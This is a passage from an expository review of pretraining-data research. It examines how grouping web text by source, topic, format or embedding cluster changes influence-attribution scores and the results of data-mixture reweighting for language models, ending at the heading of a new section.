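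### Larger and finer taxonomies

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, extends this approach to 23.6 billion web documents and 12 categories of label. Besides subject and type of page, the categories include reasoning depth, educational level, technical correctness and whether parts of the page are missing. One of the two schemes for type of page comes from WebOrganizer. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, labelled a sample of about 100 million documents. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on those labels, then labelled the rest.

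Subjects have numbers, much as in a library. Science is 5, mathematics is 51 and algebra is 512. A researcher can therefore choose how fine the groups should be, but the finer labels are less reliable. Essential AI compared Qwen's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents, using a version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two models agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.88 for the broadest subjects, 0.81 for the middle level and 0.64 for the finest, so a score for a narrow subject like algebra depends more on which model did the labelling than a score for a broad one like science. Kappa for technical correctness was 0.52.

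Each document can also have a second label in any category, which helps with pages that cover two subjects, but the labels then form a partition only if the researcher ignores the second ones. The first labels alone occur in 14.1 million combinations, or about one for every 1,700 documents, which is too many to use each one as a separate group. The researcher still has to decide which categories matter for the question.

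These labels can also show what a named dataset contains. Essential AI applied them to FineMath 3+, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for mathematics. Only 61.9% of the documents had Mathematics as their first or second label. Many of the others were about physics or economics. A study of the benefit of "mathematical data" may therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it defines that data by dataset name or by subject label.

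Topic labels are also used in training large models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models that Ai2 pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. The web pages were grouped by both WebOrganizer topic and quality level. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method for choosing the mixture. In most of their experiments, they divided the web corpus DCLM into WebOrganizer's 24 topics. In another, they imitated how a corpus changes during development by adding, removing, revising and splitting datasets until there were 64 groups.

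Chen and colleagues define a topic as a subdivision of a source, so a web page about chemistry and a PDF about chemistry belong to different groups, even though WebOrganizer would give both the same topic. The groups combine recorded sources with learned labels, as they do in CLIMB. A score for "science" therefore applies only to science text from one source.

### What embedding clusters pick up

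Wettig and colleagues divided the same 200-billion-token corpus into 24 clusters with k-means and used normalized mutual information (NMI) to measure how much the clusters overlapped with designed topic and format categories. The NMI was about 0.46 between clusters and topics but only about 0.13 between clusters and formats, close to the 0.10 between topics and formats. A page's cluster therefore indicates its topic fairly well but its format poorly.

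Although the average NMI between topics and formats is low, a few pairs do tend to occur together. Documentation, for instance, is especially common in Software Development. The 12 categories of *Essential-Web v1.0* also have low NMI, averaging about 0.08 between pairs, excluding the most obviously redundant ones.

Wettig and colleagues also tried 576 clusters, and the NMI values changed by no more than 0.03. Finer clusters can still reveal more at the same NMI, because the average entropy in the NMI formula rises with the number of clusters. If all the groups in each partition were the same size, an NMI of 0.46 with 24 clusters would mean that knowing a page's cluster removes 46% of the uncertainty about its topic. With 576 clusters, the entropy of the clusters would double and the average entropy would rise by half, so the same NMI would mean that 69% of the uncertainty is removed. For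 formats, the equivalent figures are 13% and about 20%. The real groups differ in size, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that even 576 clusters miss most of the information about format.

Embedding clustering will probably group a tutorial on balancing chemical equations with chemistry news, research abstracts and forum questions. If tutorials on any subject help a model reason, their effect will be spread across many clusters, and no single cluster's score will show it clearly. Researchers using these clusters could then conclude that subject matter drives an ability because their groups hardly differ in anything else.

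The clusters may follow topic because of how embedding models are trained, though Wettig and colleagues do not test the cause. Many of these models are built for retrieval, which means finding passages that answer a query. They are trained to give a query and a relevant passage similar embeddings, and to give unrelated texts different ones. For example, a short question about chemical equations and a long textbook passage that answers it share a subject but not a format. Training on many such pairs would make the embeddings depend much more on subject than on format.

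K-means would then strengthen this tendency, because it looks for clusters that keep the total squared distance between documents and their centers small:

$$\sum_i \lVert e_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of document $i$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the center of its cluster. A small corpus might contain a tutorial and a news story about chemistry, and a tutorial and a news story about football. If changing the subject moves a page 4 units in the embedding space, and changing the format moves it 1 unit in another direction, then dividing the pages by subject gives a total squared distance of 1, while dividing them by format gives 16. K-means with two clusters will therefore separate chemistry from football. With more clusters it could separate the formats too, but a real corpus has thousands of narrower subjects, and splitting chemistry into organic and inorganic may reduce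 the total more than splitting tutorials from news.

The classifiers offer some support for this account. Wettig and colleagues built them from gte-base-en-v1.5, the embedding model they also used for the clusters. The fine-tuned format classifier agreed with the large model on 88.9% of the confident cases, even without the URL. The text therefore contains enough information to identify most formats, and the network can learn to use it. But because fine-tuning changed the network, this does not show that the original embeddings contained that information.

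CLIMB and DataWeave used different embedding models, so the exact NMI values may not apply to them. Their topic names also don't show that the clusters formed around topics. The researchers asked GPT-4o for topics in both cases, so even a cluster made up mostly of forum posts or product pages would have been named after a subject.

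## Why can the same documents give different answers when grouped differently?

Two researchers can group the same documents and end up with groups that have little in common. For their survey of data strategies, Xu and colleagues took 115,839 documents from SlimPajama, with at most 20,000 from each of its seven sources, and compared partitions by source label, embedding and gradient. They made the embedding clusters by running k-means on the output of the embedding model that CLIMB uses, and the gradient clusters by running it on gradients from a small Qwen language model.

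With seven clusters each, to match the seven sources, the embedding clusters followed the sources more closely than the gradient clusters did. The two sets of clusters agreed with each other less than either agreed with the sources. This ranking was the same with 25 and 100 clusters, so it does not depend on having equal numbers of clusters and sources.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with NMI and with the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of all document pairs on which two partitions agree, either because both put the pair in one group or because both separate it. Partitions with many groups agree on most pairs by chance, since most pairs are separate in both. The adjusted index corrects for this:

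$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}.$$

Here $R$ is the Rand index, and $E$ is its average value when the documents are randomly shuffled among groups of the same sizes. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with pairs of documents in place of labels. An adjusted index of 1 means the partitions are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The index can also be slightly negative.

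The gradient clusters may have followed the sources less closely partly because the Qwen model had already finished training. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gradients of different sources form separate clusters early in training and overlap later.

The sample also affects the result. Two of the seven sources, C4 and Common Crawl, are too alike for any content-based method to separate well. The limit of 20,000 documents per source gives small, distinctive sources such as arXiv more weight than they have in the full corpus, which is mostly text from web pages. Agreement between sources and learned clusters could be quite different in the full corpus.

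Two partitions with low agreement can give different answers, but they don't always. If every document had the same influence score, every partition would give the same answer. The answers depend on how the scores are distributed across the groups.

### One total, divided in different ways

First-order influence, the straight-line estimate described earlier, is additive, so the group totals add up to the same grand total in any partition. Choi and colleagues prove this for arbitrary partitions, whether the groups come from labels, clustering or a random draw. Regrouping the documents therefore changes only which ones share a score.

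The variance of the document scores shows how much a partition reveals. Let $s_i$ be the score of document $i$, with a positive score meaning that the model would get worse without the document. Suppose that $n$ documents fall into $K$ groups, and that group $G_k$ has $n_k$ members with mean score $\bar{s}_k$. If $\bar{s}$ is the mean of all the scores, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{s}_k-\bar{s})^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in G_k}(s_i-\bar{s}_k)^2}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

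A table of group scores contains only the part between groups. Everything within groups disappears when each group receives a single number.

An invented example with eight documents shows how large the difference can be. Four documents come from a forum and four from an encyclopedia, and half of each are about science and half about leisure. Their influence scores for some ability are:

| | Science | Leisure |
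|---|---|---|
| Forum | +6, +4 | −5, −5 |
| Encyclopedia | +3, +1 | 0, −2 |

The scores add up to 2, and their variance is 14.4. Three partitions of these documents give the following results:

| Partition | Group means | Group totals | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Forum 0, encyclopedia 0.5 | 0, 2 | 0.4% |
| Topic | Science 3.5, leisure −3 | 14, −12 | 73% |
| Source and topic | Forum science 5, encyclopedia science 2, encyclopedia leisure −1, forum leisure −5 | 10, 4, −2, −10 | 95% |

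A researcher who grouped these documents by source would conclude that source hardly matters. If they grouped the documents by topic instead, they would conclude that science text supports the ability and leisure text harms it. Grouping by both source and topic gives four groups, of which forum science is the strongest, even though the forum as a whole has a mean of zero.

Source matters within each topic in this example. Forum documents score 3 points higher on average than encyclopedia documents in science, but 4 points lower in leisure. These differences nearly cancel when the topics are mixed, and neither the source scores nor the topic scores show them. Part of the rise from 73% to 95% is automatic, because splitting groups further can never lower the share. Smaller groups also give noisier estimates.

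Either kind of label can explain more of the variance in the scores. Suppose we swap the labels, so that the four documents now called science come from the forum, the four now called leisure come from the encyclopedia, and the old source labels become topics. The scores stay the same, but source now explains 73% of the variance and topic explains 0.4%. Which kind of label works better depends on the documents and the ability, and Xu and colleagues find that existing comparisons do not show that any one definition of a group is generally better.

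Source and topic are also independent in the example, since half of the documents from each source are about science. Two independent partitions can't together explain more than 100% of the variance, so if topic explains 73%, source can explain at most 27%. WebOrganizer's topics and formats are close to independent in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled. If scores for an ability vary mostly by topic in such a corpus, the format scores will probably differ little from each other, even if format makes a large difference within each topic.

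The partition similarly limits data mixing. Xu and colleagues show formally that a mixture weight gives every document in a group the same chance of selection. In the example, a developer who changed only the source weights could vary the average score of the selected text from 0 to 0.5. Topic weights would allow averages from −3 to 3.5, and weights for the four source-topic combinations would allow −5 to 5. The scores describe small changes in weight, so these ranges do not predict the result of training on forum science alone. But the narrow range for source weights could explain why a regression on source mixtures might find almost no difference between a forum and an encyclopedia.

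### Ranking by mean and by total

In the table above, the mean and the total rank the groups in the same order because the groups within each partition are equal in size. Real groups usually differ in size, so the two rankings can differ too. Suppose the encyclopedia had twelve science documents instead of two, still with a mean of 2. Their total would be 24, compared with 10 for the forum's two science documents. Encyclopedia science would then rank first by total, but forum science would still rank first by mean.

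If a more detailed scheme divides encyclopedia science into physics, chemistry and biology, with four documents and a mean score of 2 in each, then each of the three groups has a total of 8. Forum science, with 10, again has the highest total, although no document or score has changed.

A ranking of groups by total attribution depends partly on how finely the scheme divides each subject. WebOrganizer's Industrial topic, for instance, combines four industries. If all four support an ability, their combined total could put Industrial near the top, even if none of them would stand out separately.

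Splitting a group at random leaves the mean roughly the same, but separating unlike documents can produce groups with very different means. For example, the forum's mean of 0 becomes 5 for science and −5 for leisure. The mean also ignores how much text a group contains, so a group of twenty excellent documents may rank first even though it can supply little of the training data. Developers plan the amount of training data in tokens, so a mean per token is often more useful to them than a mean per document, which gives a short post the same weight as a whole book.

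### The spread behind a group's score

In the example, the forum and the encyclopedia have almost the same mean score, but the forum's scores range from −5 to 6 and the encyclopedia's only from −2 to 3. Choi and colleagues propose a way to measure this hidden spread. They show that a first-order estimate in effect replaces every member of a group with one representative, the average of the members' estimated effects on the parameters. Their measure, *Bregman information*, is the average distance between the members and that representative, with distance defined to account for the curvature of the training loss.

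For a single target, such as the loss on a chemistry exam, Bregman information is simply half the variance of the members' scores:

$$B(S) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i\in S}(s_i-\bar{s}_S)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of documents in group $S$ and $\bar{s}_S$ is their mean score. It is 12.75 for the forum and about 1.6 for the encyclopedia. If a study reported these values next to the group scores, readers could see that the forum's zero comes from strong effects that cancel, not from documents that have no effect.

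Choi and colleagues then tested whether a larger spread comes with a larger error in the group estimate. They used three small image classifiers: a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish, a simple neural network for handwritten digits, and a somewhat larger network for photographs of ten kinds of object. For each model, they drew 100 random groups of 1% of the training images and estimated how removing each group would change the loss on 100 test images.

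The error tended to grow with the spread. The median rank correlation between Bregman information and squared error was 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for the digit network and 0.53 for the photograph network. Correlations were weaker when the spread of the parameter changes was measured without reference to any target, at 0.76 for the logistic regression and 0.56 for the digit network. A group can therefore be fairly uniform for one ability and very mixed for another.

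The correlations fell steadily as the groups grew. They were between 0.12 and 0.15 for all three models when each group contained half of the training images. This may be because large random samples from the same dataset all have about the same spread, which leaves little variation to correlate with the error.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this result to text. To get a reference for measuring error, Choi and colleagues started from the trained model, removed the group's contribution to the loss and optimized again, with penalties for large changes in the model's outputs and parameters, instead of fully retraining. Their groups were also random, whereas sources and topics are not. In a trained model the gradients of all the training examples roughly cancel, so a random group has a mean score near zero, and the spread of its scores mostly reflects how extreme they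 are. Extreme examples probably move the parameters further, where a straight-line estimate is less accurate. We therefore can't conclude from this result that switching from sources to more uniform topic groups would make the estimates more accurate.

A few unusual members can also account for much of a group's influence. Choi and colleagues used curvature-adjusted gradients to split each random group of 6,000 digit images into two clusters. In one group, the clusters contained 5,997 and 3 images, and their estimated effects on the ten digits pointed in partly opposite directions. Across 100 groups, the ordinary sum of both clusters' contributions predicted the reference well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.978, where 1 means perfect prediction. Either cluster's contribution alone predicted it less well, with a median of 0.630 for the larger cluster and about zero for the smaller one.

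Splitting a group does not by itself improve the estimate, because the parts' contributions still add up to the original sum. Choi and colleagues therefore gave each cluster's contribution its own weight, chosen using curvature information. For the logistic regression, with 30% of the images removed, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.862 for the ordinary sum to 0.945 with two weighted clusters. A single weight for the whole group gave 0.891, so most of the improvement came from weighting the two clusters separately.

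### Effects that do not add up

Everything so far assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Heo and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a term for interactions between documents. They keep the usual estimate of how the parameters move but use a curve instead of a straight line for how the target responds:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{int}}(S) = \hat{I}(S) + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j.$$

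Here $\hat{I}(S)$ is the ordinary group influence, the double sum over pairs of documents gives the interaction term, and $H_f$ is the curvature of the target. Removing document $i$ moves the parameters by an estimated $u_i/N$, where $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$.

When the target is a loss that curves upward and two documents move the parameters in similar directions, removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate scores.

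The choice of partition now affects the total as well as its division. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the sums of the vectors $u_i$ in two groups $A$ and $B$ that have no documents in common. Then

$$\hat{I}_{\text{int}}(A\cup B) = \hat{I}_{\text{int}}(A) + \hat{I}_{\text{int}}(B) + \frac{1}{N^2}\,u_A^{\top}H_f\,u_B.$$

The last term comes from pairs with one document in each group. It belongs to neither group's score, so a table of group scores leaves it out.

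Suppose a forum and an encyclopedia each contain a copy of the same chemistry tutorial. Each copy has an ordinary influence of 1, and the interaction term adds 0.25 for every ordered pair of copies, including each copy paired with itself. Removing one copy then raises the loss by 1.25, while removing both raises it by 2 + (4 × 0.25) = 3. The copies therefore contribute a total of 2.5 if they are in separate source groups, but 3 if they are in the same topic group. C4 and Common Crawl present the same problem on a much larger scale.

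Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. The datasets included images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, as well as two sets of numerical measurements, and the models were again small. The researchers built groups of similar examples because earlier work had found that sums are least reliable for such groups. The ordinary sum ranked the groups well in some cases, but in the hardest ones its rank correlation with the retraining results was close to zero. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

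In contrast, Choi and colleagues found that the ordinary sum ranked their random groups almost perfectly, with median rank correlations above 0.98 in their main tests. The studies used different references, so the makeup of the groups may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about attribution by topic or cluster, since those methods group similar documents on purpose. Giving a uniform group a single score loses little information, but that score may be a poor estimate of the effect of removing the whole group.

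There is also evidence from a language model, although it comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. Selecting the examples with the highest ordinary influence gave an average score of 57.3, below the 63.0 from random selection. Adding their method's interaction term, which penalizes examples similar to those already chosen, raised the average to 66.9.

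The two influence methods differed only in the interaction term, so overlap among the top-scoring examples is a good explanation for the ordinary method's poor result. In a smaller test with digit images, the examples with the highest ordinary influence came mostly from a few of the ten digits.

Neither Heo and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested groups of pretraining text. The interaction term could be practical for such groups because it depends only on the sum of the vectors $u_i$ over the group, so it does not require a separate calculation for every pair. A researcher could add it to the scores of sources, topics or clusters, or calculate it between two groups to check whether they supply much the same training signal.

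## Do models train better when topics are reweighted instead of sources?

Researchers have trained some models after changing the share of text from each source and others after changing the share on each topic, to see which works better. Models trained on reweighted topics usually scored higher, but mostly by less than one percentage point. A higher score also doesn't show which text caused it.

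### Seven sources against twelve topics

Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison in the early version of their paper, from February 2025. They divided SlimPajama once into its seven sources and once into DataWeave's 12 topics, and applied the same mixing rules to both partitions. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens of each mixture and averaged each model's accuracy over nine tasks: three on general knowledge, four on commonsense reasoning and two on reading comprehension.

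One of the rules was temperature sampling. If group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the corpus, its share of the training text becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more equal. DataWeave's Entertainment topic is about 22 times as large as Relationships, but at $T = 2$ it would supply only about 4.7 times as much text.

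The other rule was RegMix, which fits a regression to small proxy models. The later version of the paper, *Topic Over Source*, adds two more rules. DoReMi uses small models to find weights that keep the loss low on the worst-performing group. In PerfRe, researchers set the weights by hand, based on performance on downstream tasks. In the table, the scores for temperature sampling and RegMix come from the early version, and those for PerfRe and DoReMi come from an online summary of the later version by Peng and colleagues.

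| Mixing rule | Seven sources | Twelve topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sampling | 43.81 | 44.67 | 0.86 |
| RegMix | 43.89 | 44.39 | 0.50 |
| PerfRe | 44.63 | 45.23 | 0.60 |
| DoReMi | – | 45.00 | – |

The uniform-sampling baseline scored 43.49 in the early version. According to the same summary, the advantage of topics over sources grew from 0.5 to 0.7 points with a 3.3-billion-parameter model.

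With temperature sampling, reweighting topics instead of sources raised the reading comprehension score from 25.8 to 27.7 but slightly lowered the commonsense reasoning score, from 45.5 to 45.0.

Temperature sampling also doesn't depend on which text is helpful. It only shifts sampling weight from large groups to small ones, so it works well if the small groups happen to be the useful ones. In DataWeave, Entertainment is about four times as large as Science. If GPT-4o had kept films, games and music as separate topics, the same rule would have given them a larger combined share, and the result might have been worse. The 0.86-point advantage therefore depends on group sizes as well as on grouping by topic instead of source.

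### The topics that helped

Peng and colleagues also tested the topics one at a time by training a model on another 30 billion tokens, either chosen at random or with one topic given extra weight. The table shows how some of the single-topic runs differed from the random one, in percentage points.

| Topic given more weight | General knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension | Average of nine tasks |
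|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +3.86 | −0.46 | +1.49 | +1.42 |
| Relationships | +0.76 | +1.15 | +0.50 | +0.88 |
| Health | +0.73 | +0.97 | +0.51 | +0.79 |
| Education | +1.39 | −0.23 | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| Lifestyle | +1.03 | +0.12 | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| Entertainment | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The other six topics changed the average by between −0.02 and +0.21 points, which is too little to rank them with any confidence.

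Science has the largest average gain mainly because of the choice of tests. The three general-knowledge tasks, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ, all consist of science questions. Their gains alone would have raised the average across all nine tasks by 1.29 points. The topics might have ranked differently if these three tasks had tested history instead.

Similarity of subject is an unreliable guide to which text will improve a test score. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier to label the test questions by topic. Science was the largest topic in all three of these tests, which fits the idea that text on a test's subject helps with that test. But the most common topic in the commonsense tests was Lifestyle, and extra Lifestyle text raised commonsense scores by only 0.12 points, while extra text on Relationships, a much smaller topic, raised them by 1.15.

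They then trained models from scratch on hand-adjusted mixtures. Adding 30 percentage points to the weight of Science gave an average score of 45.06, and adding ten points each to Science, Relationships and Health gave 45.23, the highest score in the early version. However, these three topics had already shown the largest gains on the same nine tasks in the continued-training runs. Choosing topics by their results on these tasks gives the mixtures an advantage on them, so the comparison with RegMix, which did not choose its weights this way, is not quite fair.

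The weights must add up to 100%, so each of these adjustments changed the share of every topic. When Peng and colleagues raised Science from 5.73 to 35.73, the weights summed to 130. Dividing by that total gave Science about 27% of the training text and cut every other topic by 23%. In another run, they lowered Entertainment from 23.91 to 10, which gave it about 12% of the text and raised every other topic by 16%. That run's average score was 44.58, about a point above the baseline, but the improvement could have come from less Entertainment or from more of the other 11 topics.

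### Regrouping instructions by meaning

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *R&B*, short for "Regroup and Balance", but mostly on instructions with answers instead of web text. They discarded the original categories, embedded the examples and clustered them with k-means. In the second step, they adjusted the weights of the clusters during training with the rule

$$p^{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, G\,p}{\lVert G\,p \rVert}\right).$$

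Here $p$ holds each cluster's share of the evaluation data, and each entry of $G$ measures how closely the gradients of two clusters align. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and $\lambda$ controls how unequal they can become. A cluster receives more weight if training on it also improves the model on clusters that are common in the evaluation data.

The table compares the two steps. "Equal shares" means that every group supplied the same amount of training text. Lower loss is better.

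| Dataset | Groups, original → new | Loss with original groups, equal shares | Loss with new groups, equal shares | Loss with new groups, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-15k | 8 → 7 | 2.788 | 2.761 | 2.765 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38 → 30 | 2.591 | 2.454 | 2.381 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, unfamiliar tasks | 60 → 100 | 2.877 | 2.871 | 2.859 |
| S1 reasoning traces | 54 → 10 | 0.7517 | 0.7449 | 0.7449 |

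The models were small, with 125 million parameters for the first three datasets and 500 million for the reasoning traces, which are worked solutions to hard math problems.

Regrouping lowered the loss in all four cases, and on Dolly-15k and the reasoning traces it accounted for the whole improvement. But because the new groups get equal shares of the mixture, an example in a small cluster appears more often in training than one in a large cluster. Regrouping therefore also gives extra weight to whatever kinds of text end up in small clusters. The benefit depends partly on group sizes, as it does with temperature sampling.

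The original eight categories of Dolly-15k were types of task, such as brainstorming, summarization and creative writing. Most of the seven new clusters shared a subject, such as music, sport or popular culture, although one still consisted mainly of summarization and information extraction. This fits the earlier evidence that embedding clusters follow topic more than format. The comparison on Dolly-15k is therefore closer to topics versus formats than to topics versus sources.

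The benefit also depended on the method used to set the weights. With Skill-It, regrouping Super-NaturalInstructions raised the loss from 2.632 to 2.812. With Aioli, regrouping raised the loss on unfamiliar tasks from 2.883 to 2.947. The regrouped Aioli run had half as many training steps as the run with the original groups, which may explain the increase.

Most of these runs were short. When Ge and colleagues trained on the original Dolly-15k categories for 40,000 steps instead of 2,000, weighting the categories equally gave a loss of 2.733, and their own weighting method gave 2.723. Longer training therefore improved the model more than regrouping had. In web pretraining, models usually train on most documents only a few times, so it is unclear whether a regrouping advantage would shrink in the same way.

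### Three partitions of the same web pages

Wettig and colleagues compared learned groups with one another. They couldn't compare them with sources, because their whole corpus came from Common Crawl. They divided the corpus in three separate ways, into 24 topics, 24 formats and 24 embedding clusters.

They applied RegMix to each partition, training 512 proxy models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each. The targets were the losses on two benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The loss measured how well a proxy model predicted the correct answer after seeing five worked examples.

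They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, capping each group at 6.5 times its natural share. They needed only 29 billion of the corpus's 200 billion tokens, so a group would run out of documents at about 6.9 times its share. They then trained one-billion-parameter models on the chosen mixtures and tested them on nine tasks.

| Training data | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tasks |
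|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Reweighted clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
| Reweighted topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Reweighted formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats combined | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

Wettig and colleagues combined topics and formats by multiplying each topic's weight by each format's weight, so they did not have to train new proxy models for all 576 pairs.

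All three partitions improved the average, and the gaps between them are only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Their ranking also depends heavily on which tests are included. Topics lead because they did much better on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, three tests of school science. On the other six tasks, topics averaged 53.9, compared with 54.0 for the original mixture, 55.2 for formats and 55.4 for clusters. The topic mixture also lowered the score on HellaSwag, one of the two benchmarks it was supposed to improve.

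The weights differed greatly between the two targets. For MMLU, the search favored the topic Science & Technology most, followed by History and Health, and the formats Academic Writing and Q&A Forums. For HellaSwag, it favored the topics Home & Hobbies and Fashion & Beauty and, very strongly, the format Tutorials. Many of HellaSwag's questions come from the how-to site WikiHow, and WebOrganizer counts cooking recipes as tutorials. More tutorials might therefore teach a model how everyday activities usually unfold or just make it more familiar with the style of the questions, and the mixture would look the same either way.

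*GEM* (2026) replaces ordinary k-means with an algorithm that produces more balanced clusters. Combined with mixing methods such as DoReMi and RegMix, it raised the average accuracy of 1.1-billion-parameter models by up to 1.2%. This gain is about as large as the gaps between reweighting by source and by topic, so a comparison of one topic partition with one source partition may depend on how the researchers formed the topics.

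### The mixture hidden in a quality filter

A quality filter selects individual documents, but it also changes the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu's filter, for instance, increases the share of science articles and reduces the share of celebrity news. To measure how much of the filter's benefit comes from this change in mix, Wettig and colleagues counted the topics and formats among the pages that the filter kept, then drew random pages from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions.

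The filter raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.2. Training on random pages with the same mixture of topics and formats raised it to 53.8, which is 84% of that gain, and recovered 73% of the gain on MMLU. Matching only the topics recovered 29% of the average gain, and matching only the formats recovered 33%. DCLM's filter, which selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised the average to 55.1, but matching its mixture of topics and formats recovered only 35% of the gain.

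These percentages are less precise than they seem, because FineWeb-Edu's filter gained only 2.6 points in total, and a half-point change would shift the 84% considerably. The difference between the two filters is still large. Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to come from the kinds of page it selects, while DCLM's filter seems to rely more on choosing good pages of each kind.

Wettig and colleagues also found that the two models differed in perplexity on held-out text, even though one recovered 84% of the other's gain in accuracy. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. It was 12.1 after training on the original corpus, 12.9 after training on random pages in the filter's proportions, and 14.7 after training on the filtered pages. The filter therefore changed the model much more than matching its proportions did.

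Even when the mixture is good, it still matters which pages are chosen from each group with the same topic and format. With the mixture from the previous experiment, random pages gave an average of 54.6. When Wettig and colleagues kept the same target mixture but used FineWeb-Edu's filter to choose the best pages in each group, the average rose to 56.2. DCLM's filter raised it to 56.1.

### A useful lever and a cause

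Giving a group more weight can improve a model's score even if the group does not cause the ability. Suppose that only worked explanations help on science exams, whatever their subject, and that 60% of Science pages contain one, compared with 10% of other pages. Raising Science from 5.7% to 27.5% of the training text would then raise the share of pages with worked explanations from about 13% to 24%, and the model would improve. The Science pages without explanations would contribute nothing, and a page that explains a recipe step by step would help as much as one that explains a physics problem.

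In this example, adjusting the weight on Science changes the model in the desired direction because the topic contains many pages with worked explanations, which produce the effect. A better partition would separate pages with worked explanations from pages without them, but a developer who had only topic labels would never discover this. One could test this explanation by adding Science pages without worked explanations in one training run and pages on other subjects with worked explanations in another.

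The size of the improvement also doesn't show which partition better captures causes, because reweighting one partition can help more for unrelated reasons. Twelve topics allow more kinds of mixture than seven sources do. Group sizes also matter, because Wettig and colleagues limited each group to 6.5 times its share of the corpus. A group that makes up 1% of the corpus can therefore supply at most 6.5% of the training text, while one that makes up 4% can supply 26%. Their embedding clusters were more even in size than their topics, so the search had more room to give any one cluster a large share.

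Nor is the weight of a group in the best mixture a measure of how much it contributes. Let $L$ be the loss on the target and $w_i$ the weight of group $i$. At the best mixture, every group whose weight is above zero and below its upper limit satisfies

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \mu,$$

with the same constant $\mu$ for all of them. If the slopes for two groups differed, the developer could lower the loss by moving a little weight from one to the other, so the mixture would not be the best one. A group with 30% of the text and a group with 3% can therefore have exactly the same effect at the margin. The large group may simply take longer to run out of new things to teach the model.

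The weights are even weaker evidence of what would happen if a group were removed entirely. Peng and colleagues improved their model by giving Entertainment less than half its usual weight, but Entertainment still made up about 12% of the training text. Removing the rest might have harmed the model, since a model can learn things from even a small amount of text on one topic that it can't learn from other topics.

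Mixing experiments can provide causal evidence because a training run is an intervention, whereas Thrush and colleagues calculated correlations from existing models. If two runs differ only in their mixtures, and their scores differ by more than the usual variation between runs, then the change of mixture caused the difference, even if only some documents in the reweighted group were responsible. Similarly, a trial can show that willow bark relieves pain before anyone knows which chemical in the bark does it. More Science text can therefore cause better exam scores even if the improvement comes only from the worked explanations in it.

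This reply is right about groups as wholes, and the best support for it comes from the runs in which Peng and colleagues increased the share of one topic at a time. The gain of 3.86 points on general-knowledge tests is evidence that replacing a random selection of text with one that contains more Science improves a model's answers to science questions. Because the extra Science displaced other text, the gain reflects both changes. It also applies to Science as DataWeave defines it and to the pages in SlimPajama. Another corpus might have fewer worked explanations under the same label.

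An optimized mixture gives weaker evidence about any one group. RegMix changed the shares of up to 24 groups at once, so the final training run shows only that the combined changes helped. The 512 proxy models vary the groups separately and could in principle show each group's effect, but only for models with 50 million parameters. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), likewise lists poor transfer between models, objectives and validation sets among the field's main problems.

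The single-topic design could also separate the effects of topic and source, which none of these studies has done. A researcher would raise the share of Science text while holding the shares of all seven sources fixed, then raise the share of one source while holding the shares of all 12 topics fixed. If only the first change helped, that would be evidence that topic matters independently of source, at least in that corpus. The existing comparisons let topic and source vary together, so the half-point to one-point advantage of reweighting topics may come partly from the sources that supply the favored topics.

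## How does the choice of taxonomy change which text appears to support an ability?

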